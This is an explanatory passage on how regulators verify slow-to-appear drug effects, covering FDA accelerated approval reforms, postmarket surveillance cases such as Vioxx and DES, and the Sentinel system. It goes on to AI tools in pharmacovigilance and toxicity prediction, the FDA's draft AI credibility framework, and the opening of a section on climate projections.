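Congress changed the law in December 2022, while Makena's case was still open. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It can set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, and can withdraw approval if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for removing a drug.

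The first of these powers probably matters most. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial running. Doctors then made it part of standard care, which made it increasingly hard to recruit trial patients. The drug also changed owners. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

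In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA says it will generally treat a confirmatory trial as under way if the trial has a realistic completion date, has made enough progress to make that date credible, and is already enrolling patients. The agency may require full enrolment before approval if recruitment looks especially difficult. It also allows for exceptions in rare diseases. In September 2025, it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity before enrolment in the confirmatory trial had begun. The drug treats Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company had until early 2026 to begin enrolling.

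The FDA has used the faster withdrawal procedure in one contested case. It removed Pepaxto, a myeloma drug, seven months after proposing to, less than a quarter of the time Makena took. More often, the company agrees to withdraw when the FDA asks. The FDA withdrew six cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since 2021, but this push began before the new law, so the law does not account for all of the increase.

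The FDA has not used its powers consistently. Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, failed its confirmatory trial in 2024, and advisers voted that the data did not support full approval. The FDA refused to grant it but left the drug on sale while the agency considered more data. In 2025, after further safety problems, the FDA asked the company to withdraw Ocaliva, and the company did.

Sarepta, the company behind Exondys 51, also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time taken to stand up, looked better, and parents considered those gains meaningful. The FDA granted full approval for boys who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who could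 not. Several patients then died of liver failure. Under new leadership, the FDA skipped the withdrawal procedure and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, but it later dropped that demand for boys who could walk. Exondys 51 is still on sale ten years after its approval, although Sarepta's confirmatory data for it are overdue.

### Who gained and who lost

The argument for accepting these failures is that some of the drugs work and people would have died waiting for them. Early HIV drugs came through this pathway, as did imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck says the pathway brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

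Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and a final decision, and that these people gained 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022. That averages five months each, but three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gain. Forty-one of the 90 indications produced none, and four appear to have shortened lives.

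About 30,000 people, or 17%, took a drug for a use that the FDA or the maker later withdrew. Altogether, 48% took drugs for uses that showed no survival benefit. Some may have felt better, which the study did not measure. Others had side effects or passed up an alternative. The additional cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. Each year of life gained cost $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

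These estimates come from a model that fits a simple curve to median survival times in trials and applies it to Medicare patients, who are often older and sicker than trial volunteers. They also depend on the assumption that, without accelerated approval, patients would have had to wait until the FDA converted the drug to regular approval. These details probably don't affect the broad pattern of large gains from a few drugs and little or no gain from many.

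Early access to a drug can also leave patients worse off. Oxbryta, a drug for sickle cell disease, received accelerated approval in 2019. Later data linked it to more of the painful crises the disease causes and to a higher risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends partly on how long each kind of drug stays on provisional approval. Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of working. If it works, each patient gains G from early access, and if it does not, each patient loses H through side effects and missed alternatives. With the same number of patients starting treatment each month, accelerated approval does more good than harm if

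p × G × (months before a good drug is confirmed) > (1 − p) × H × (months before a bad drug is removed)

If the two periods are equal, G only has to exceed H for a drug with an even chance of working. But the breast cancer indications with a survival benefit spent an average of 16.3 months on accelerated approval, while those without one spent an average of 36.4 months before conversion or withdrawal. At that ratio, G has to be more than 2.2 times H. The 31,245 Medicare patients who took these drugs early gained an average of 19 days of life.

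## Drug safety surveillance after approval

A confirmatory trial can prove a drug's benefit and still miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 or takes 20 years to appear. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence for as long as a drug is on sale. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed the 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, the agency had acted on 130 of them, nearly a quarter, by withdrawing the drug, adding a boxed warning or issuing a safety communication.

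A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger surveillance powers. Among drugs that needed a safety action within five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Across all the drugs, however, Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how soon the FDA acted.

### What trials miss

Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that at least one of them has liver failure is 26%, and a single case would look like a coincidence. If there are no cases, the trials can only rule out a risk above about one in 1,000, by the same calculation as for the pipes that ran for two years without a failure. If five million people then take the drug, about 500 of them will have liver failure.

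A bigger trial could detect that harm, but not one that appears only after the trial has ended.

Harms that resemble common illnesses are also hard to notice, because a patient's doctor has no reason to blame the drug. A drug that raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5% harms 50 in every 10,000 users each year, far more than the liver failure does, but each of those heart attacks looks like any other.

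### Counting reports

The oldest method of surveillance is *spontaneous reporting*. Doctors, patients and drug companies report harms they suspect a drug has caused, and regulators search the reports for patterns. The World Health Organization set up an international programme in 1968, after the thalidomide disaster, and the programme's database, VigiBase, now takes reports from more than 100 countries.

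*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. The reports that are filed don't show how many people took the drug without a reaction, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. Analysts instead check whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, a method called *disproportionality analysis*.

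Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports for one drug and 200,000 for all others:

| | Reports that mention the event | Reports that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds in the two rows:

ROR = (20 / 980) / (1,000 / 199,000) ≈ 4.1

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain this one drug-event pair. But analysts screen thousands of pairs. Among 10,000 pairs with no real connection, about 250 would have an interval entirely above 1.

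A ratio of 4.1 justifies a closer look, and drug safety specialists call such a finding a *signal*. It does not mean that the drug makes the event four times as likely. The ratio would be the same whether 50,000 people or five million had taken the drug, and the drug's users may also be prone to the event because of the disease they take it for.

Publicity can change the ratio even when the risk has not changed. If a news story prompts 20 more people to report the event for this drug, the ratio doubles to 8.1. Publicity about a different drug can hide the signal. If 4,000 people report the same event for a competing drug, those reports are added to the "all other drugs" row, and this drug's ratio drops to 0.8.

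### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

The FDA approved Merck's arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999. In June 2000 it received the results of a trial with 8,076 patients, in which 0.5% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack or naproxen lowered it.

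The FDA had Merck add a warning to rofecoxib's label in April 2002. The decisive evidence came from a trial designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Among its 2,600 patients, 3.5% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo. The difference emerged after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

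Spontaneous reports contributed almost nothing to this decision. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found that VigiBase received its first report of a heart attack on rofecoxib at the end of 2003. The drug's disproportionality score, a more conservative version of the ratio above, crossed the usual alarm level of 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. By 2008 the score had reached 48.5. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them after the public warnings.

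Medical records held the evidence much earlier, because doctors record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug. In seven European databases, Patadia and colleagues found that by the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent while patients were taking rofecoxib as when they were not, a ratio that later settled at around 2. Merck's explanation, that naproxen protected the heart, could not account for rofecoxib users faring worse than people who took neither drug. However, the method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and analysts at the time would have had to wait another six to twelve months for the data.

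Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two better-controlled methods on the records of British family doctors. One compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and it gave a clear signal after three years. The other was a *case-crossover* design, which compares each patient's drug use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods, so differences between patients, such as smoking history, largely cancel out. It gave a signal after two years, with a risk 3.9 times as high on the drug.

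That figure is probably too high because, as the researchers note, a case-crossover study overstates the risk when prescribing is rising, as it usually is in a new drug's first two years. Over the full five years the estimate was 1.8, close to the ratio in the colon trial. The researchers also cite a Danish study with a related design that found the association after 18 months.

In each of these studies, researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. Anyone screening every drug in 2000 would also have had other alarms to investigate. The FDA also had a worrying trial result that year, but the withdrawal came more than four years later. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol blames Merck and the FDA for this delay. In August 2001, he and colleagues had called for a trial to measure the risk to the heart. Merck answered each unfavourable study of patient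 records by insisting that only randomised trials could settle the question, but it did not run a trial designed to measure the risk, and the FDA did not demand one.

### Sentinel

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system that searches for harms instead of waiting for reports. That system, Sentinel, has run at full scale since 2016. Insurers and other partners put their records of diagnoses and prescriptions into a common format so the FDA can run the same analysis on all of them. According to the Sentinel Initiative (2025), the system is currently adding data on 138.7 million people, and its records go back to 2000.

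The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to follow up suspicions that arise elsewhere. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes how a published case of dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking nadolol, a beta blocker, led the agency to check how often this happened in children taking beta blockers. The agency then changed the drugs' labels. It has also lifted a restriction partly because of Sentinel data, ending a programme in 2025 that had required documented blood tests for patients taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug.

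The FDA has also begun screening widely used new drugs without suspecting a particular problem. By the end of 2024, this screening had produced two statistically significant alerts, too few to judge how well it works. The FDA closed both after an initial review.

The main weakness of the FDA's Sentinel system for detecting late harms is that Americans change insurers. A person who switches plans may get a new identifier, and their earlier prescriptions then appear to belong to someone else. The database holds 1.5 billion person-years for 405 million patient identifiers, an average of 3.7 years each. That is long enough to detect the harm from a drug like rofecoxib. But for 20 safety concerns between 2022 and 2024, the FDA decided that its main Sentinel system did not follow patients long enough to capture the outcome, which in most cases was cancer.

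### Diethylstilbestrol and the next generation

From 1938 to 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. An estimated two to four million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to the case report *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. In the 1960s doctors noticed a cluster of clear-cell vaginal cancers in women aged 15 to 22, although vaginal cancer is rare and mostly affects women over 50.

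Herbst and Scully described seven adolescents with vaginal cancer in 1970. A year later, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer linked the disease to DES, a drug the patients' mothers had taken during pregnancy. By then American doctors had been prescribing DES for 33 years, and some other countries kept using it into the 1980s.

About one exposed daughter in 750 developed the cancer. A trial that enrolled 2,000 pregnant women on DES and followed their roughly 1,000 daughters for 22 years would have found one or two cases on average. The full verification lag is longer than 22 years. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) mentions a review of 420 cases in which most patients were young, with a second, smaller peak at age 42. Doctors have diagnosed the disease in a woman of 55.

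Doctors found the link because the cancer was so rare in teenagers that seven cases stood out. The drug also slightly raises the daughters' risk of breast cancer, but that cancer is common, so no doctor could have noticed the increase from a handful of patients. A bibliography in BCPP's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES)* lists a study of that risk published in 2006, 35 years after doctors found the first link.

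Finding a harm like this systematically requires a record of what the mother took, a link from her to the child, and a way to look up the child's illnesses decades later. Researchers seldom have all three. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) used cancer registries, which collect diagnoses from the whole US population, to study whether the risk persisted as the daughters aged. They had to use birth year as a stand-in for exposure, so they compared women born from 1947 to 1971 with women born earlier. This dilutes any effect, because most women born in those years were never exposed. The gas company in Waterloo had the same problem because it recorded its pipe only as "plastic".

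Sentinel now links 13.5 million deliveries to the babies' own records. If mothers had taken a drug with the same risk as DES in 1% of those pregnancies, about 90 of the daughters would eventually develop the cancer. If Sentinel could still follow one in ten of the daughters at age 22, it would contain about nine cases. That would be enough to detect the increase in a disease that teenagers almost never get, but Sentinel would miss a small rise in breast cancer.

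Patient registries can fill part of this gap. They enrol people who have a certain disease or take a certain drug and follow them individually, so a change of insurer doesn't have to end the record. They are expensive, and people drop out. The FDA has promised to settle by September 2027 how it will choose which studies of drugs in pregnancy to require, using both registries and electronic records.

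### AI in drug safety monitoring

Many adverse event reports arrive as free text, and some are duplicates. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which replaces several separate databases that together received about six million reports a year. Its AI tools digitise reports and remove personal details, and it publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication will help outside researchers, but it doesn't make the reports more complete, and news of a sudden cluster spreading on social media could prompt more reports of the same kind.

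The most detailed guidance on such tools is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), written by regulators, drug companies and academics brought together by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Its examples include language models that extract data from case reports, software that finds duplicate reports, and models that help judge whether a drug caused a reaction. Because the technology changes too fast to prescribe particular uses, the report sets out seven principles: a risk-based approach, human oversight, validity and robustness, transparency, data privacy, fairness, and accountability.

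The first principle largely determines how to apply the others. An organisation should ask how badly a mistake could hurt people and whether the system will act alone. A person should make high-stakes decisions with the machine's help, while the machine can make routine ones and a person can check the results.

CIOMS also warns about test results for tools that look for rare things. Developers often need to add positive cases to the test set, or there would be too few to measure anything. Take a tool that catches 95% of the reports it should flag and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a test set in which half the reports are real cases, 95% of its flags are correct. In a database where one report in 1,000 is a real case, fewer than 2% are. A developer could truthfully advertise that 95% of flags are correct to a buyer with such a database, whose reviewers would have to read more than 50 false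 alarms for each real case the tool finds.

These tools process evidence faster, but they can't recover prescriptions that nobody recorded. CIOMS also expects AI to spread further into clinics, where it could help doctors prevent adverse reactions. This creates a new difficulty in checking the predictions.

### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

Suppose a model predicts that a patient on a blood thinner will bleed, the doctor stops the drug, and the patient does not bleed. The prediction will look like a false alarm in the records even if stopping the drug prevented a bleed. Likewise, a utility that digs up every pipe its model flags as dangerous will never learn which of them would have burst.

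Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To spare patients needless side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. These patients then die even sooner, which makes the model look better than before.

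A made-up example shows how the usual checks go wrong. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. If all of them are treated, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months, and the model predicts exactly those rates. Researchers often measure such a model by its *AUC*, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table also gives the average Brier score, where lower is better.

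| What the hospital does with the predictions | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| Stops radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours | 20 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.205 |
| Adds an effective drug for fast-growing tumours | 60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.245 |

Both scores improve when the hospital's decision leads to 20 more deaths and get worse when it prevents 20. An inspector who trusted the scores would keep the harmful policy and end the good one.

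An inspector can't tell whether the model helps or harms patients by checking its calibration. The model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, so it is wrong by 20 percentage points in both cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either no patient's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. A model that changes outcomes will therefore lose its calibration, whether the changes are good or bad.

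The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. The researchers used simulated data, not hospital records. They show that accurate models can do harm under ordinary conditions, but not how often this happens. Still, they point out that the FDA's and the European regulator's plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, and the monitoring duties in AI law will need to avoid the same mistake.

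### Randomised deployment

If other treatments change around the time a hospital adopts a model, comparing patients before and after can't isolate the model's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which the hospital randomly chooses some doctors to receive the model's predictions while the others work as before, then compares how the two groups' patients fare. Randomising doctors rather than patients makes sense because a doctor who has learned from the model that fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook can't forget this when treating a patient without its predictions.

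Such a trial need not be large or long if the outcome comes quickly. In the radiotherapy example, the harmful policy lowers six-month survival from 55% to 45%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Randomising doctors instead would require more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial would need roughly twice as many patients, or 38 doctors in each group. A large hospital network could enrol that many patients within months and have the result six months later.

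For outcomes that take 20 years, a short trial can only measure a surrogate, and CAST showed that a drug can improve the surrogate while killing patients. Randomisation is still useful because the two groups remain comparable after the trial ends. If the hospital keeps a record of each patient's group and the model version it used, researchers can look the patients up in cancer and death registries decades later. Keeping this record costs very little, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

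## AI predictions of toxicity submitted to drug regulators

Registries and insurance records can reveal a drug's harms only after people have taken it. Before that, a regulator has to judge from laboratory evidence whether the drug is likely to be safe, and for decades most of that evidence has come from animals. Companies now also submit predictions from AI models, and the FDA wants such models to help replace some animal studies. If a drug might cause a cancer that takes 20 years to appear, the regulator has to decide before it can check either kind of evidence against what happens to patients.

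### How a toxicity model works

Developers train the model on substances whose effects they already know. Software converts each molecule into a list of numbers that describe features such as its size, how readily it dissolves in fat and which groups of atoms it contains. Developers can add laboratory measurements, such as how many liver cells die at a given dose. Each substance also has a *label*, the answer that the model learns to predict, such as "damages the liver" or "does not damage the liver". The model learns which combinations of features are associated with harm, and uses them to estimate the probability that a new molecule is harmful.

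Some of these patterns are familiar to chemists. Aromatic amines caused bladder cancer in dye workers, so a model trained on such compounds will probably predict a higher risk for a new molecule containing the same group of atoms. Antibodies are large proteins and need different models. FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* describes models that use an antibody's amino acid sequence to predict whether patients' immune systems will react against it.

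Drug companies often look for molecules unlike any existing drug, so a new molecule may be out of distribution for the model that predicts its toxicity.

### Few labels for slow harms

A test on cells can take days, and the US government's Tox21 programme has measured the toxicity of thousands of chemicals. A standard cancer study in rodents takes about two years, and FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) puts the number of animals at more than 1,000 per product. Human evidence is even scarcer. Doctors took decades to link DES to cancer, and many other known human carcinogens, such as asbestos and tobacco smoke, have little in common with a new drug.

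The labels for cancer are also less certain. Suppose 50 rats take a substance for two years and none develops a tumour. By the same calculation as for the clean pipe trial, this rules out only a risk above about 6%, yet a database may list the substance as "not carcinogenic". Testers compensate by running an accelerated test, in which animals get much larger doses than patients would take. A very large dose may cause tumours through a mechanism that does not operate at normal doses, so a "carcinogenic" label can also be wrong for patients.

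The FDA's roadmap says that validated alternatives to animal tests exist for allergic skin reactions and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for chronic toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. It also says that no comprehensive database of human and animal toxicity exists. The FDA plans to build one, partly by expanding Tox21, but by April 2026 it had done only the preliminary work. Pooling old records will help most with harms that researchers have already measured.

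### The FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

On 10 April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to reduce, refine or potentially replace animal tests with methods that include "AI-based computational models of toxicity" and tests on human cells (quoted in Werner, Klock and Reynolds, 2025, *FDA Announces Plan to Phase Out Animal Testing Requirement*). Congress had made this possible in 2022 by explicitly allowing companies to use non-animal evidence when they apply to start human trials. The FDA is starting with monoclonal antibodies, engineered proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. Within three to five years, it aims to make animal studies the exception in safety testing.

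At first, companies would mostly submit AI predictions alongside animal data, so that the FDA could gain experience with both. In a few pilot cases, the FDA would waive an animal study and monitor the drug closely through its clinical trials. It also raised the possibility of a randomised study comparing three and six months of animal testing, with and without AI, and said it would track, as far as feasible, how often new toxicities were first found in people. The study and the tracking would provide good evidence on whether the change is safe, at least for harms that appear within a few years.

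Most of the progress by April 2026 was in rules and procedures. Under draft guidance from December 2025, antibody makers do not need the usual six-month monkey study if they combine a three-month study with an assessment of all the other evidence. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, which can cost $50,000 each. A similar assessment can replace some rodent cancer studies. Further draft guidance in March 2026 set out the criteria the FDA will use to judge non-animal methods, including relevance to human biology and technical soundness.

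The FDA also approved its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, in December 2025. The tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies in clinical trials. It does not predict toxicity, and a pathologist can check its scores against the same biopsy immediately.

The FDA rated every goal in its roadmap as achieved or exceeded and wrote that the changes were "already saving lives", both human and animal. It supported this with estimates of animals spared but gave no comparable figures for patients. Its list of accomplishments includes neither the randomised study nor a count of toxicities first found in people.

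### Are the models better than the animals?

Animal tests can miss dangerous reactions in people. In 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. Within minutes, all six had a life-threatening immune reaction, because the antibody's target works differently in people. The FDA says tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But in a paper the FDA cites on this case, Vessillier and colleagues (2015) found that whole-blood tests predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly.

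The FDA also argues that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never gain approval. That figure does not measure how often animal safety tests are wrong. Many of the drugs fail because they do not work, so 90% could fail even if the safety tests were perfect. The figure also leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped.

The same omission complicates the most impressive figure in the FDA roadmap. In a validation study, the Liver-Chip, a small device containing living human liver cells, identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. These drugs had reached patients because animal tests had not stopped them, which makes it hard to compare the chip with animal tests. The Liver-Chip is not an AI model, but comparing an AI model with animal tests raises the same difficulty.

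Suppose 100 candidate drugs would damage human livers, and animal tests stop 60 of them. If the chip catches 87% of the remaining 40, a company that uses both tests lets about five through. If the company drops the animal tests, the result also depends on how many of the other 60 the chip catches, and nobody has given those drugs to patients. If it catches half of them, about 35 dangerous drugs get through, only five fewer than with animal tests alone. Good results from adding a new test to animal tests are therefore weak evidence for replacing them.

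The roadmap cites research in which models that combined Tox21's cell tests were as reliable as animal tests, and sometimes more reliable. This is encouraging for the effects that cell tests can measure. However, a cancer model trained on rodent studies will tend to repeat the studies' errors and add its own. Suppose a rat study catches 80% of the drugs that cause cancer in people and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Suppose also that a model predicts the rat study's result correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the study's.

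| | Rat study | Model trained on rat studies |
|---|---|---|
| Human carcinogens caught | 80% | 68% |
| Other drugs wrongly flagged | 20% | 32% |
| Chance that a cleared drug causes cancer, if 10% of candidates do | 2.7% | 5.0% |

The developer could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy, but replacing the rat study with the model would nearly double the risk that remains after a drug is cleared. A model could do better if it also learned from human data, or if it averaged out random errors in the rat studies. A model is also far cheaper than a rat study, so a company can screen thousands of molecules before making any of them. But its developers would need data on human outcomes, the scarcest kind, to show that it predicts human cancer better than rat studies do.

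### How the FDA would judge a model

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a seven-step framework for assessing AI evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines *credibility* as evidence-backed trust in a model's performance for a particular use, so the same model can be credible for one use and not for another.

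The company first states the *question of interest*, the decision that the model will inform. In the FDA's main example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to know which participants are at low enough risk to go home.

It then defines the *context of use*, which covers what the model predicts, how the company will use the output and what other evidence it will consider. For Drug A, a model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory values and other baseline data, and that prediction alone determines who goes home.

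The third step is to rate the *model risk*, which combines two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high. In another example, an AI system uses images to check how full the vials of Drug B are, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the model's influence is low, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

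The company then plans how to show that the model is credible, and a riskier model needs more evidence. The company should describe the model and its training data, test the model on independent data, such as results from a different clinical trial, and report its performance with confidence intervals. If people will work with the model, the test should measure how well they perform together. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with it early.

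In the last three steps, the company carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and determines whether the model is adequate. If the company or the FDA finds the model inadequate, the company can add other kinds of evidence to rely less on the model. It can also test the model more rigorously, add training data, introduce safeguards, try a different modelling approach or decide not to use the model for that purpose.

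The framework makes companies state what would go wrong if the model were mistaken. But the predictions in both of its examples can be checked quickly. Doctors would presumably see a reaction to Drug A within about a day, and staff can measure a vial immediately.

The framework does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs. Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, therefore does not need a credibility assessment just because Insilico Medicine found it with generative AI. It still has to pass a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that it had treated the trial's first patient on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The FDA does not have to trust the AI that found rentosertib, because the trial will test the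 drug itself. But if a company uses an AI prediction to skip a study of whether its drug causes cancer, no trial of ordinary length will test that prediction.

### Still a draft in late 2026

The FDA has not finalised the framework. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-EMA Good AI Practice Guidelines in Drug Development* (2026), updated on 15 October, describes it as a nonbinding draft, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still calls it a draft. RAPS reports that the agency's drug centre has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, mostly for cancer drugs.

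Changes at the top of the agency may slow the work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading the FDA's AI efforts. In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. (The agency now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, under an executive order.)

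The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten principles for the use of AI in drug development in January 2026. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) asks developers to define the context of use, match their testing to the risk, document their data and re-evaluate models on a schedule. Much of this repeats the draft framework in more general terms. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* points out that the principles are not formal guidance, but the EMA says they will underpin future guidance and that work on an EU guideline has begun. None of the ten principles addresses predictions that take decades to check.

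Developers also lack a settled way to update models that support drug applications. Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, explains that makers of AI medical devices can agree with the FDA in advance on future changes to a model, but that no equivalent formal procedure exists for drugs.

### A pill that people take for 20 years

Suppose a company develops a daily pill for high blood pressure. An AI model predicts that the drug does not cause cancer, and the company wants to skip the two-year rat study. Many patients would start the pill in their forties, and any cancers might appear 20 years later.

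The question of interest is whether long-term use raises the risk of cancer. In the proposed context of use, the model would predict this from the drug's structure and some cell tests, and its prediction would replace the rat study. The decision consequence is high because millions of people might take the pill for decades. It would be much lower for a drug that treats a rapidly fatal disease, since few of those patients would live long enough to develop the cancer.

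If the prediction is the only evidence about cancer, the model's influence is also high. The company could reduce that influence by adding mutation tests, six-month animal studies and the record of similar drugs. By the reasoning in the Drug B example, the model risk might then fall to medium. But in that example, staff measure a sample of vials, which directly checks what the AI system estimates. A mutation test or a six-month study can miss a cancer that develops slowly by another mechanism, so this extra evidence deserves less weight than the vial measurements.

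The company next has to compare the model's predictions with observed data. Suppose it uses 200 substances the model has not seen, 60 of which cause cancer in rats, and the model correctly identifies 48 of the 60. Its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 88%. The draft calls for this kind of result, but the rats are a surrogate for patients, and the interval does not include the uncertainty about how well results in rats predict cancer in humans. The draft also sets no pass mark, so the company and the FDA would have to agree on whether 80% is enough.

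The risk rating also leaves out how long a mistake would go unnoticed. The FDA mentions in a footnote that some risk management tools consider how easily people can detect a harm, but its own rating uses only severity and probability. It could therefore give the same rating to a model that misses a drug's risk of liver failure and a model that misses another drug's risk of cancer. Suppose each drug harms one user in 1,000, and a million people start each drug every year. If the liver failures appear quickly and the FDA withdraws that drug after three months, it will have harmed about 250 people. If the cancers take 20 years to appear, 20 million people will have started the other drug by then, and about 20,000 of them will have developed cancer or will go on to do so.

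The draft also doesn't say who should eventually check the cancer prediction. Its advice on maintaining models focuses on manufacturing, where a model stays in use and staff can keep monitoring it. The cancer model makes its prediction once, before approval. By the time cancers appear, Sentinel may have lost track of the patients and the company may no longer have the model.

As a compromise, the FDA could use the framework's option of adding safeguards. It could approve the pill on condition that the company archives the model and its prediction, enrols early users in a registry linked to cancer records, and starts the rat study at once instead of skipping it. This would not reduce animal use, and the study would still only provide evidence about rats. But if the rats developed tumours, the FDA would know after about two years, when two million people would have started the pill instead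 of 20 million.

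## Climate projections and AI models of the climate

Climate scientists have already waited decades to check their predictions, much as a regulator may wait 20 years to learn whether an AI was right that a pill does not cause cancer. They have published model calculations of future warming since 1970 and can compare some of them with 40 years of later measurements. Most of the old models predicted global temperature well. AI models now imitate such calculations with a small fraction of the computing power, but they are too new to have a similar record. In several tests from 2026, they had trouble with climates unlike those they had learned from.

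### Projections and forecasts

Unlike a forecast, a *projection* is a claim about what will happen if certain conditions hold. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the example of an airline that estimates its earnings if travel grows by 2% and if it grows by 5%. If travel then grows by 3%, the airline cannot compare either estimate directly with its actual earnings.

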